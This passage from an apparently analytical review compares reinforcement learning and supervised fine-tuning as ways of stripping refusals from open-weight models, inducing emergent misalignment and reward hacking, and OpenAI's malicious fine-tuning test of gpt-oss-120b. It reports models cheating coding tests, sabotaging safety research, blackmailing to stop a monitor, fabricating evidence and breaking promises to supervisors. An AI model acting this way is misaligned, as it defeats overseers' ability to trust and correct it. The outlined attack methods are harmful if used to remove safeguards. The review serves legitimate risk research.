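They also tested whether the retrained models could answer expert questions for a malicious user. They rewrote multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity so that the person asking states a harmful purpose. The original Qwen model answered 15 per cent correctly, which is worse than guessing among four options, presumably because it refused so many. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 65 per cent, and the best SFT run reached 52 per cent. The reinforcement learning run contained no reference answers from which to learn biology or chemistry, so the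 model must have known most of this already, and the increase came from removing refusals.

### One prompt and fifteen models

*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, February 2026) reported the broadest test so far. The Microsoft team used GRPO on fifteen models of 7 to 20 billion parameters from six families, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. One version of the method used a collection of harmful prompts, and the other used a single, fairly mild request related to misinformation.

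They compared both versions with two methods that edit weights directly. Abliteration uses the difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusing. It then edits the weights, without any training run, so that they no longer add activity in that direction. TwinBreak finds parameters linked to safety and removes them. Its code didn't support five of the models, so its average covers only ten.

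The combined score is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of the original model's performance retained on six ordinary benchmarks. A model that answers 90 per cent of harmful requests and retains 80 per cent of its original performance scores 72 per cent.

| Method | Average combined score |
|---|---|
| GRPO, many prompts | 81% |
| GRPO, one prompt | 79% |
| Abliteration | 69% |
| TwinBreak | 58% |

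Training on a single prompt about misinformation also weakened refusals on unrelated subjects. On Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harm, the share of requests that gpt-oss-20b answered rose from 13 to 93 per cent. Refusals on different subjects probably share some common mechanism, which training on any one of them weakens. If the model had learned them separately, training on misinformation shouldn't make it answer requests about violent crime. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, found much the same with eight prompts from a single category, although training on privacy prompts generalised less well.

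Russinovich and colleagues didn't include an SFT baseline, so their results can't show that reinforcement learning beats SFT. Reinforcement learning's lead over abliteration is also unreliable. The abliterated models were copies uploaded by members of the public, and the four Ministral copies performed poorly, with an average combined score below 40 per cent. One of them solved 2 per cent of school mathematics problems, compared with 85 per cent for the original. Another, judging by its name, was an edit of a 2024 model rather than the one Microsoft tested. On the other eleven models, GRPO with many prompts scored only about four points higher than abliteration, and GRPO with one prompt scored about the same as abliteration. Abliteration scored higher than either version of GRPO on three of the newer Qwen models, including both Qwen3 models.

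Training on a single prompt also harmed performance in ways that the average does not show. Qwen3-14B solved 92 per cent of school mathematics problems before training, 91 per cent after training on many prompts and 71 per cent after training on one.

### What supplied the rewards

In all three studies, a trained model graded the answers during training.

| Study | Grader during training | Grader of the finished models |
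|---|---|---|
| *HarmRLVR* | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
| Feng and colleagues | Safety classifier built on DeBERTa, a small language model | BeaverDam-7B, a safety classifier, and Llama-3.1-70B |
| Russinovich and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Classifiers specific to each benchmark |

Kabir and Tiganj follow *HarmRLVR* in calling their method RLVR, but they list as a limitation that a language model supplies the reward "rather than a strictly verifiable checker". *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) observes that outside mathematics and code, the verifier is nearly always a proxy, such as a learned judge or a rubric.

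At most, these experiments show that automatic judging has become cheaper. The researchers used existing models as judges. Feng and colleagues used a classifier of the kind built to detect unsafe text, which can also be used to reward harmful answers. The choice of judge didn't matter much either. When *HarmRLVR* replaced Qwen3-8B with a DeepSeek-R1 model as the judge, the attack success rate on Llama 3 fell only from 97 to 94 per cent.

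Graded scores may also have helped where compliance was rare. The original gpt-oss-20b complied with almost no requests on four of the five safety tests, so a yes-or-no check for full compliance would usually have given the same score to all the responses GRPO compares, leaving it no difference to learn from. However, none of these studies compared a graded judge with a yes-or-no rule.

None of the three teams tried a fixed rule, so their results don't show whether one could have worked too. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports a possible exception, in which tampered training data weakened refusals even though the reward came from verifiable tasks.

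### Were the example answers to blame?

The strongest argument for reinforcement learning in these studies is that it leaves a model's abilities intact. This argument depends on a fair comparison with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and there are several reasons to doubt the quality of the example answers used in the SFT runs.

SFT lowered scores much more on school mathematics problems than on competition problems. With medium steps, it cut the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 89 to 33 per cent on school problems but only from 70 to 61 per cent on competition problems. In *HarmRLVR*, Llama 3's score fell from 81 to 52 per cent on school problems and from 29 to 28 per cent on competition problems. If the models had lost mathematical ability, they should have done badly on the hard problems too. SFT seems more likely to have changed how they answered, perhaps by teaching them to reply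 without showing their working, although neither team tested this.

SFT also doesn't always cause losses. Three of the five *HarmRLVR* models kept or improved their accuracy after SFT on answers from the large Gemma model. *TamperBench* (2026) tested several attacks on 21 models and found that the most harmful one, a form of supervised training, typically maintained utility. That attack raised the average StrongREJECT score to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning of all weights and 0.81 for ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA.

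Kabir and Tiganj found the largest losses. They partly replicated *HarmRLVR* on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and added abliteration. All three methods brought harmfulness close to the maximum. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics.

| Model | Original | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 75% | 84% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 2% | 78% | 77% |

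Llama's score on a coding test fell from 68 per cent to zero after SFT. A drop to zero is the result of a failed training run, not the normal effect of SFT. Kabir and Tiganj did face a difficulty, because stopping SFT earlier left the model noticeably less compliant than the one trained by reinforcement learning. But they ran each configuration only once, and they acknowledge that differences in the training settings may explain part of the loss.

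Reinforcement learning can also ruin a model. In *HarmRLVR*, larger step sizes cut Llama 3's average accuracy from 81 to 55 per cent, and still larger ones brought both accuracy and harmfulness to zero. The successful runs used much smaller steps than SFT did, so the comparison between the two methods partly reflects step size. Feng and colleagues' small-step SFT runs suggest that step size doesn't fully explain the difference, at least for Qwen.

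A fairer test would use SFT on answers that match the model's own style and quality, but none of these teams ran one. From this evidence, I think reinforcement learning makes it easier to keep a model's abilities, but a competent person with good example answers could often keep them with SFT.

### Graders in training and in testing

The test in *HarmRLVR* gave reinforcement learning an unfair advantage because it largely rewarded the same things as the training. GPT-4o-mini scored the finished models using the same five descriptions of harmfulness that Qwen3-8B had used to assign rewards during reinforcement learning. The SFT models had not been trained against those descriptions. *HarmRLVR* compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings with human ratings of 50 answers and found exact agreement on 43. But the human raters used the same descriptions, so this only shows that GPT-4o-mini applied them properly.

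Feng and colleagues have stronger evidence here. They noticed that a model could learn to write answers that the reward classifier rated as harmful but people considered harmless, so they used different models for scoring. One of these, Llama-3.1-70B, scored answers out of ten and required them to be coherent, realistic and useful to the person asking. On StrongREJECT, it gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 9.1 after reinforcement learning and 7.8 after the most harmful SFT run. In this study, reinforcement learning therefore kept its advantage over SFT when the grader changed.

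Some safety classifiers also report high attack success rates for models that produce nothing useful, so the rate alone can't show whether a model is dangerous or broken. The abliterated Ministral model that solved 2 per cent of school mathematics problems had an attack success rate of 90 per cent on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but scored less than 1 per cent on StrongREJECT, whose evaluator gives graded scores for compliance.

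Kabir and Tiganj dealt with this by counting only answers that complied with the request and passed a separate validity check. On Qwen, 56 per cent of answers met both conditions after reinforcement learning and 54 per cent after SFT or abliteration, so the three methods were nearly equal. On Llama, the figures were 66 per cent for reinforcement learning, 60 for abliteration and 31 for the damaged SFT model.

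### Larger models

The largest model in these comparisons has 20 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Within the range tested, size made little difference. Russinovich and colleagues found that GRPO with many prompts did about as well on the seven models of 12 to 20 billion parameters as on the eight smaller ones. When Feng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, its harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 1 to 79 per cent, the same level as the 7-billion-parameter version. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) removed refusals from gpt-oss-20b through a commercial training service, again with a reward model.

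The models tested span only a threefold range of sizes, which is weak evidence about a model more than thirty times larger than the biggest of them. A larger model might refuse more consistently, leaving less variation for GRPO to use, and the extra samples that Qwen3-8B needed show that this can matter. But gpt-oss-20b refused nearly everything on most tests and still began to comply after training on one prompt. OpenAI itself used reinforcement learning in a worst-case test of its gpt-oss series. The method seems likely to work on much larger models, though these small experiments can't show how much it would cost.

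### Changes beyond refusal

The evidence conflicts on whether removing a model's refusals also changes how it assesses harm. Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, and its average rating fell from 8.0 to 6.0 after training on the single prompt. Kabir and Tiganj asked their models whether requests broke safety policy and whether a safe assistant should refuse them. After reinforcement learning, the models gave almost the same judgements as the originals but complied with the requests. The two teams used different models, questions and judges, so either result could be specific to its set-up.

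Kabir and Tiganj also told the retrained models to reflect on safety before answering. This cut the average harmfulness of the Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning from 5.0 to 1.0, but that of the Qwen model trained with SFT only from 4.8 to 4.1. They conclude that reinforcement learning preserves a model's ability to recognize harm and SFT destroys it. Their Llama results don't fit this conclusion, because harmfulness fell by similar amounts in both cases, from 5.0 to 2.7 after reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 after SFT.

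A clearer side effect appeared in harmless conversations. When asked about things that don't exist, the original Llama model answered as if they were real 16 per cent of the time, and the version trained by reinforcement learning did so 97 per cent of the time. The rate was 98 per cent after SFT and 13 per cent after abliteration. The reinforcement-learning version also claimed to have done things it had no means of doing. Rewarding compliance had apparently taught the model to look compliant whether or not it could help. Fifty more training steps, with a reward for admitting its limits, cut the 97 per cent rate to 2 per cent, and the model still answered most harmful requests.

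## Experiments on wider changes in a model's dispositions

Kabir and Tiganj's Llama model shows that removing refusals can change other behaviour too. But that model was too eager to seem helpful, which is much narrower than a general tendency to deceive or manipulate people. Researchers have produced such general tendencies in several open-weight models. SFT has done this fairly reliably when trainers chose suitable examples. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has done it only sometimes, mostly as a side effect of teaching the model to cheat.

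### From bad code to bad behaviour

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to behave badly on a narrow task can make it behave badly elsewhere. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, asserting for example that humans should be enslaved. They called this emergent misalignment. How often it appeared depended heavily on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original rate of 20 per cent came from eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards, while the rate on 48 preregistered questions was 6 per cent.

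OpenAI soon showed that the effect doesn't need example answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) first reproduced it by SFT on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for ways to make money quickly. The team then used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, to give bad advice in three fields and to write insecure code. Instead of supplying bad answers, they had a second model grade each of o3-mini's replies and reward the inaccurate ones. o3-mini became broadly misaligned in several of the four cases.

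A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it in some way. In GPT-4o they found a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger in the misaligned versions, and they called it a toxic persona. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. If retraining mostly activates a character that the model has already learned to imitate, it shouldn't need much data. The misalignment is also easy to undo, since SFT on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

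A judge model gave the rewards, so this experiment doesn't show what a fixed rule can do. Longer training also made the answers incoherent, so the team reported the last version whose answers still mostly made sense. Under RL, a version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary one, whereas safety training had made no meaningful difference to GPT-4o under SFT. The sampling theory predicts this kind of difference between RL and SFT.

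### Twelve open-weight models

GPT-4o and o3-mini are closed models, and open-weight models have proved less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. Their abstract gives a range of 8 to 671 billion parameters, but the results also include a Qwen model with 4 billion. They trained each model with LoRA on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code, to isolate the effect of the flaws. They ran everything twice with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples.

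In the test, the models completed 240 unfinished sentences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each completion from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. One sentence began with a friend's betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1's completion described ending the friendship after the model was trained on secure code, and threatening the friend with a gun after it was trained on insecure code. The table shows how much lower the version trained on insecure code scored than the version trained on secure code, for the five models with any significant effect.

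| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed emergent misalignment with both seeds, while the other seven models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, showed it with neither. Across all thirteen models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the average drop in alignment was 0.67. That figure depends on the few largest models and on an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size. Models that were better aligned at the start also dropped further.

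For each of the seven runs with a significant effect, Schreiber and Goldstein then found the last copy of the model saved before its alignment dropped significantly. On average, these copies had already acquired 93 per cent of the skill of writing insecure code. Five had at least 90 per cent, and the worst had 75 per cent. They conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long and that developers can avoid it by stopping early.

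The separation may be less clean than this suggests, because a copy without a significant drop could still have a small one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters on several kinds of bad advice and found that misalignment usually grew as the error on the training data fell. They also tried different learning-rate schedules when training on risky financial advice, but none produced a model that had learned the advice equally well and stayed clearly better aligned.

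Early stopping protects people who fine-tune in good faith, but somebody who wants a misaligned model can keep training or choose different data. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, all twelve open-weight models became significantly misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this while preserving 90 per cent of task performance. Part of the misalignment follows directly from the training, because several of the test categories concern harm and safety, but seven of the twelve models also did worse on a separate test of truthfulness. With the right data, the effect doesn't require a very large model. Wang and colleagues cite other work in which 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining 99 per cent coherent.

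### Cheating on tests that a program runs

None of these experiments used a rule-checked reward. Running tests on a model's code provides such a reward, but a model that tampers with the tests gets the same reward as one that solves the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat in this way can also cause emergent misalignment.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes Anthropic's experiment, which used coding tasks from the company's own production training. Anthropic told the model about several loopholes, either in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents, which are machine-written articles meant to teach a model their contents. Models that learned to exploit the loopholes then misbehaved on tests unrelated to coding. They sabotaged safety research,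 cooperated with malicious people and pretended to be better aligned than they were.

Outsiders couldn't check this directly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. In March 2026, Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open tools, competition programming problems and four open-weight models. Four-fifths of the reward depended on passing the tests and the rest on the format of the answer, so a program could compute all of it. When the prompt described the loopholes but told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most configurations. With synthetic documents instead of prompt hints, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but the two gpt-oss models did not.

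The models cheated consistently, but their misalignment varied from run to run. These are some of the most misaligned runs, with the share of answers a strict judge counted as misaligned.

| Model and source of hints | General questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 2% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1% | 7% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompt | 1% | 18% | 4% |
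| Olmo 7B, documents | 3% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 2% | 9% | 25% |

The general questions come from Betley and colleagues, and the other two tests are role-plays. In one, the model learns that its operators plan to install a system that would detect misalignment, and it has information it could use to prevent this through blackmail. In the other, it works as a trading assistant that will gain influence if a human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate the evidence. Even the 65 per cent figure should be treated with some caution, because the same Olmo model also drifted slightly towards misalignment when the team trained it in the same way with the loopholes closed.

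Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak results. Their models may have been too small, or the three loopholes may have been so easy to memorise that the models could exploit them without developing a general tendency to cheat. Open-weight models may also associate cheating with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does. Or they may have a weaker self-concept, and a model needs some stable self-concept to generalise from "I do bad things" to "I am bad".

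A later replication found a clearer effect. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests they had altered to be wrong. The prompt described ways to cheat. The runs that learned to cheat were cheating on nearly every problem within 24 updates. Those runs also became more misaligned on a combined score from ten measures, including both role-plays, while runs that never learned to cheat did not. When Jose and Stastny added a statement to the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but its misalignment stayed about as low as in the runs without cheating. The wider misalignment therefore seems to depend on how the model interprets cheating, and not only on the code it writes.

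However, Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misalignment in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026). They trained gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of coding tasks with loopholes, without giving either model hints or documents. Both models discovered ways to cheat, and gpt-oss often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. The models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but their failure rates on the misalignment tests stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. SFT on the data from the original discovery did misalign both models.

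Yudelson and Ivanov think that their models learned a set of tricks rather than a new character. They think hints or documents may lead a model to treat cheating as a single trait with bad connotations, which would explain why the other teams saw more misalignment. They also admit that their training may have been too weak. The teams also used different measures, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Jose and Stastny included ratings for whether the model had done anything disappointing or anything that deserved attention, while Golechha and colleagues counted only clear malice, self-interest or deceit.

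OpenAI's results fall between these extremes. Wang and colleagues examined a relative of o3-mini that had been trained with a rule-checked reward and had learned to tamper with tests about 80 per cent of the time. It scored zero on their main misalignment test. But compared with a version trained under a stricter grader, it more often claimed to have used tools it didn't have to answer questions, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its task.

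Some models are hard to train even to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of loophole. The team tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models, chiefly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for loopholes. The team also tried SFT on 371 examples of cheating, and the effect differed greatly between model families. On types of loophole absent from the examples, gpt-oss-20b cheated in about 25 per cent of cases without being asked, and Qwen3-32B in fewer than 5 per cent. When the prompt did ask, both found about 35 per cent of the loopholes, so Qwen was able to cheat, but the training had barely changed its inclination to do so.

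Qwen models don't always show this resistance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces two training environments in which Qwen3-4B learns to exploit its reward, one by letting it overwrite the tests and the other by partly rewarding flattery in medical conversations. An outsider would probably have to search for a combination of model and task that works, and the published successes don't show how many combinations failed.

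### Siding with the grader

Tests for malice can miss a subtler change, in which a model may learn to base its behaviour on what it predicts the grader will reward, even where its users or developers want something else. Such a model would look well behaved as long as the grader rewarded good behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure reward-seeking. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Any difference in how the copies then behave shows how far the model follows the grader over the leadership.

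Researchers applied the method to stages of a reinforcement learning run that had made OpenAI's o3 more capable and included no safety training. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke promise when the grader wanted honesty |
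|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's 87 per cent was close to its rate before it had seen any documents. Its response to the belief that honesty is rewarded changed most, which suggests that it may already have assumed that graders care about finished tasks. The team found a similar pattern in a test about falsifying reports. They also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across fourteen sets of tasks. On average, the late model followed the style the grader supposedly preferred more than the early one did, while its preferences among users, leadership and the law changed little. The increase in following the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the others.

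Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 before and after Redwood Research trained them to cheat on coding tests. Switching the grader's preference about one coding style changed the original gpt-oss's use of that style by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's use by 86. For Kimi, the effect rose only from 2 points to 15. Yudelson and Ivanov started from the same two models and saw almost no hostility after similar training. A rule-checked reward can apparently make a model's behavior depend much more on its grader's preferences without making the model hostile.

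The o3 evidence comes from one training run, and training on the documents might have changed more than the beliefs they described. Making a model side with the grader would also be an odd goal for an outsider, since the model's behaviour would depend on what it believed about grading in each situation. The result is stronger as a warning about side effects, because OpenAI had not set out to teach the model to break promises.

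### Aiming for a chosen disposition

Someone who deliberately retrains a model usually wants a particular tendency, and SFT lets them train the model on examples of it. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers about economics that leaned either left or right. The answers were factually defensible and passed automated moderation. The models shifted in the chosen direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste, while their accuracy on school mathematics changed by no more than one percentage point. The team replicated the effect on Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google.

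The trainers controlled the direction of the change better than its extent. Some answers went well beyond anything in the economics data, such as those endorsing political violence or a link between race and IQ. Someone trying to give a model a subtle bias might therefore make it noticeably extreme.

SFT can also make a model favour a particular party. To check their measurement, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to favour the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to act on behalf of that party, kept the transcripts in which it did what the party wanted, and trained on them with the instruction removed. The versions trained to favour the grader and the leadership behaved as intended in nearly every comparison. The version trained to favour users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets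 of tasks. The original model had already favoured the grader, and OpenAI had trained it to rank company policy above users' requests, so making it favour users required a larger change.

Reinforcement learning lets a trainer specify a result without demonstrating how to achieve it. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to argue for conviction in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A larger Qwen model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict after each of three arguments. The reward was model-judged, since it was almost entirely the change in that reported likelihood.

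Training made both models more persuasive. With a stubborn juror whose probability of conviction started at 10 per cent, the smaller model raised it by 49 percentage points before training and the larger one by 37. After 100 updates, both raised it by 86 points, out of a possible 90. The models also became much less honest. They had a fixed list of evidence to argue from, but their invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. When they later tried to sell a house or give nutrition advice, they invented more claims than the original models did.

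Training strengthened the models' use of invented evidence, distortion and pressure on the juror, although nobody had rewarded lying. These tactics were among those most strongly associated with a change of belief, so the increase is much what the covariance law predicts. Logical argument was also associated with success, but the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest ways of persuading the juror. The models may not have been lying in the full sense, since the trained versions were also worse at recognising that their claims were false. The Qwen model that played the juror also counted the fabrications, so the exact totals could reflect what it fails to notice.

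An outsider can try to make a model more persuasive with some confidence of success, if a simulated listener is a good enough stand-in for a person. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion (2026)* describes a reward taken from the listener model's internal state after every turn. Training with this reward raised the share of conversations that ended in full acceptance by 16.7 percentage points over the best GRPO training that rewarded only the final outcome.

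The effects of other social rewards have been harder to predict. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained eleven open-weight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users, some of whom wanted approval for harmful choices. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others. When the models acted as therapists, larger ones did less harm, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. Larger models did more harm when they acted as general assistants giving advice (+0.81) and in political conversations (+0.72). In the political conversations, the models echoed each user's ideology rather than developing a political slant of their own. Most existing safety tests didn't predict which models would behave harmfully.

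The team also found that GRPO kept some of a model's original caution, whereas training on answers from other sources bypassed it. Together with OpenAI's finding about safety training, this suggests that SFT is more dependable when the trainer can write or generate examples of the disposition, and that reinforcement learning is more useful when the trainer can measure a result but can't say how to get it. None of these teams used both methods to target the same disposition in the same model, so the comparison is indirect.

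Rule-checked rewards have the weakest record when used to choose a model's disposition. Yudelson and Ivanov tried to produce misaligned cheaters by telling models during training that cheating was evil, hoping the models would come to see themselves as bad. The models kept cheating, never mentioned the warning and became no more misaligned.

Jose and Stastny had one success, when they trained Llama on about 19,000 synthetic documents claiming that models which cheat also judge moral questions by their consequences. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone, but together they made the model reason that way far more often. The same technique failed to make cheating harmless. After training on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour, the model described cheating favourably, but learning to cheat left it more misaligned than models that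 had not been trained on the documents.

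## A developer's test of a well-funded attacker

Outside researchers have cheaply removed refusals from models of up to 20 billion parameters. A well-funded group could start from a larger model and try to teach it new skills. OpenAI simulated such an attack before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process the paper calls malicious fine-tuning. The retraining almost eliminated the model's refusals but had much less effect on its capabilities.

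### The attacker and the two aims

The imagined attacker has technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This profile roughly matches the funded organisations in Tse and colleagues' top tier. The budget is an assumption about the attacker, not a record of what OpenAI spent.

Wallace and colleagues also assume that the attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, that would cost about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum. The assumption therefore probably depends mostly on the attacker lacking the expertise and data such a project needs.

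The team separated removing refusals, which they call anti-refusal training, from adding capability. Dangerous capability can also grow as a by-product of harmless work, since skills in biology and security have legitimate uses. Neither aim involved a broad disposition, such as a tendency to deceive users, and the tests measured refusals and skills.

For both aims, the team mainly used reinforcement learning, with the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Few outsiders have comparable software. The team judged the results against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches the framework's "High" level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

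### Refusals and biology

An extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts brought refusals close to zero. The model kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a graduate-level science test, after what the team calls mild tuning of the training settings. This result matches what outsiders found on smaller models and suggests that a model of this size is no harder to change for someone with OpenAI's tools. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary, since Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work that removed safeguards by supervised fine-tuning.

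For biology, they added training on specialist questions and on searching the web. They also built a set of laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model, because gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding such errors. The table shows the retrained model's scores on OpenAI's four tests. The expert scores weren't all calculated the same way. Some come from the experts' most common answers, and others are the score that only the best fifth of experts exceeded.

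| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | about 20% | Above | Below |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | Below | One point above |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36% | Below | Below |

OpenAI's o3 was the main comparison because it was a strong closed model that the company had already rated below High. Its one-point deficit is too small to mean much, and in the model card, which covers the final release rather than the near-final version in the study, o3 is ahead on that test too. SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, helped run four further tests, on which the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average. The retrained model scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek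 R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, with web browsing.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool, so much of the improvement didn't come from new biological knowledge. The released model scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer them, so removing refusals alone would have raised its score. The released model could already use a browser, so an attacker might get part of the benefit without any retraining. Asking several copies of the model and taking the most common answer didn't help further.

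### Security challenges

Capability training had the least effect in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are competition exercises in breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system or decoding hidden data. The model could use a command line and a web browser. The researchers kept professional-level challenges out of training and used them as the final test, counting a challenge as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeded.

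The score rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. OpenAI puts the gap at three percentage points in the model card. The team also tested the model on five simulated networks, where it had to carry out a whole attack step by step. Every model they tested, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints.

Removing refusals and using a browser had raised the biology scores, but made little difference on the security tests. The original model never refused these tests. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74 per cent of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

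The team also tried SFT, training gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from a precursor of o3. Since imitating another model's style can itself do damage, they also tried having gpt-oss reword the solutions first. Neither version helped. Letting the model choose among several possible next steps helped only slightly, and no method they tried besides reinforcement learning added more than four percentage points. They estimated that solving three-quarters of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws on a private machine, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

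This comparison gives little support to the idea that reinforcement learning is better than SFT at adding dangerous skills. Neither method achieved much, even with a stronger model available to supply the example solutions.

### Where a rule can do the scoring

A capture-the-flag challenge suits a rule-checked reward unusually well. Its designer hides a string of characters, the flag, where a player can reach it only by exploiting a weakness or breaking a code. A program then compares the string the model submits with the flag. A long random string is practically impossible to guess, so a correct answer is good evidence that the attack worked. The trainer doesn't have to demonstrate the attack or understand how the model carried it out.

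Complying with a harmful request produces no such string, so a person or a model has to judge the answer. Wallace and colleagues deliberately publish only an outline of their methods, and they say simply that they rewarded compliance. The outside studies of refusal removal all used a trained model as the judge.

Biology falls somewhere between the two. A program can mark a multiple-choice question from an answer key, but a grader has to read and judge a written explanation of why an experiment failed. OpenAI used language models to grade the written biology tests. Matching an answer key is also weak evidence that somebody could do the laboratory work.

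| Target of the training | What can judge success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with unsafe requests | A person or model that reads the answer | Refusals near zero |
| Biology | An answer key for multiple choice, a reader for written answers | Higher scores, mostly from compliance and browsing |
| Security challenges | A program that compares two strings | Change within the margin of error |

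Rule-checked rewards save the most labour when a program can recognise success from a result such as a retrieved flag, a passed test or a correct number. These results are signs of capability. Honesty and concern for others seldom produce a result that a program can check, so rule-checked rewards should be more useful for adding skills to an open-weight model than for changing its values.

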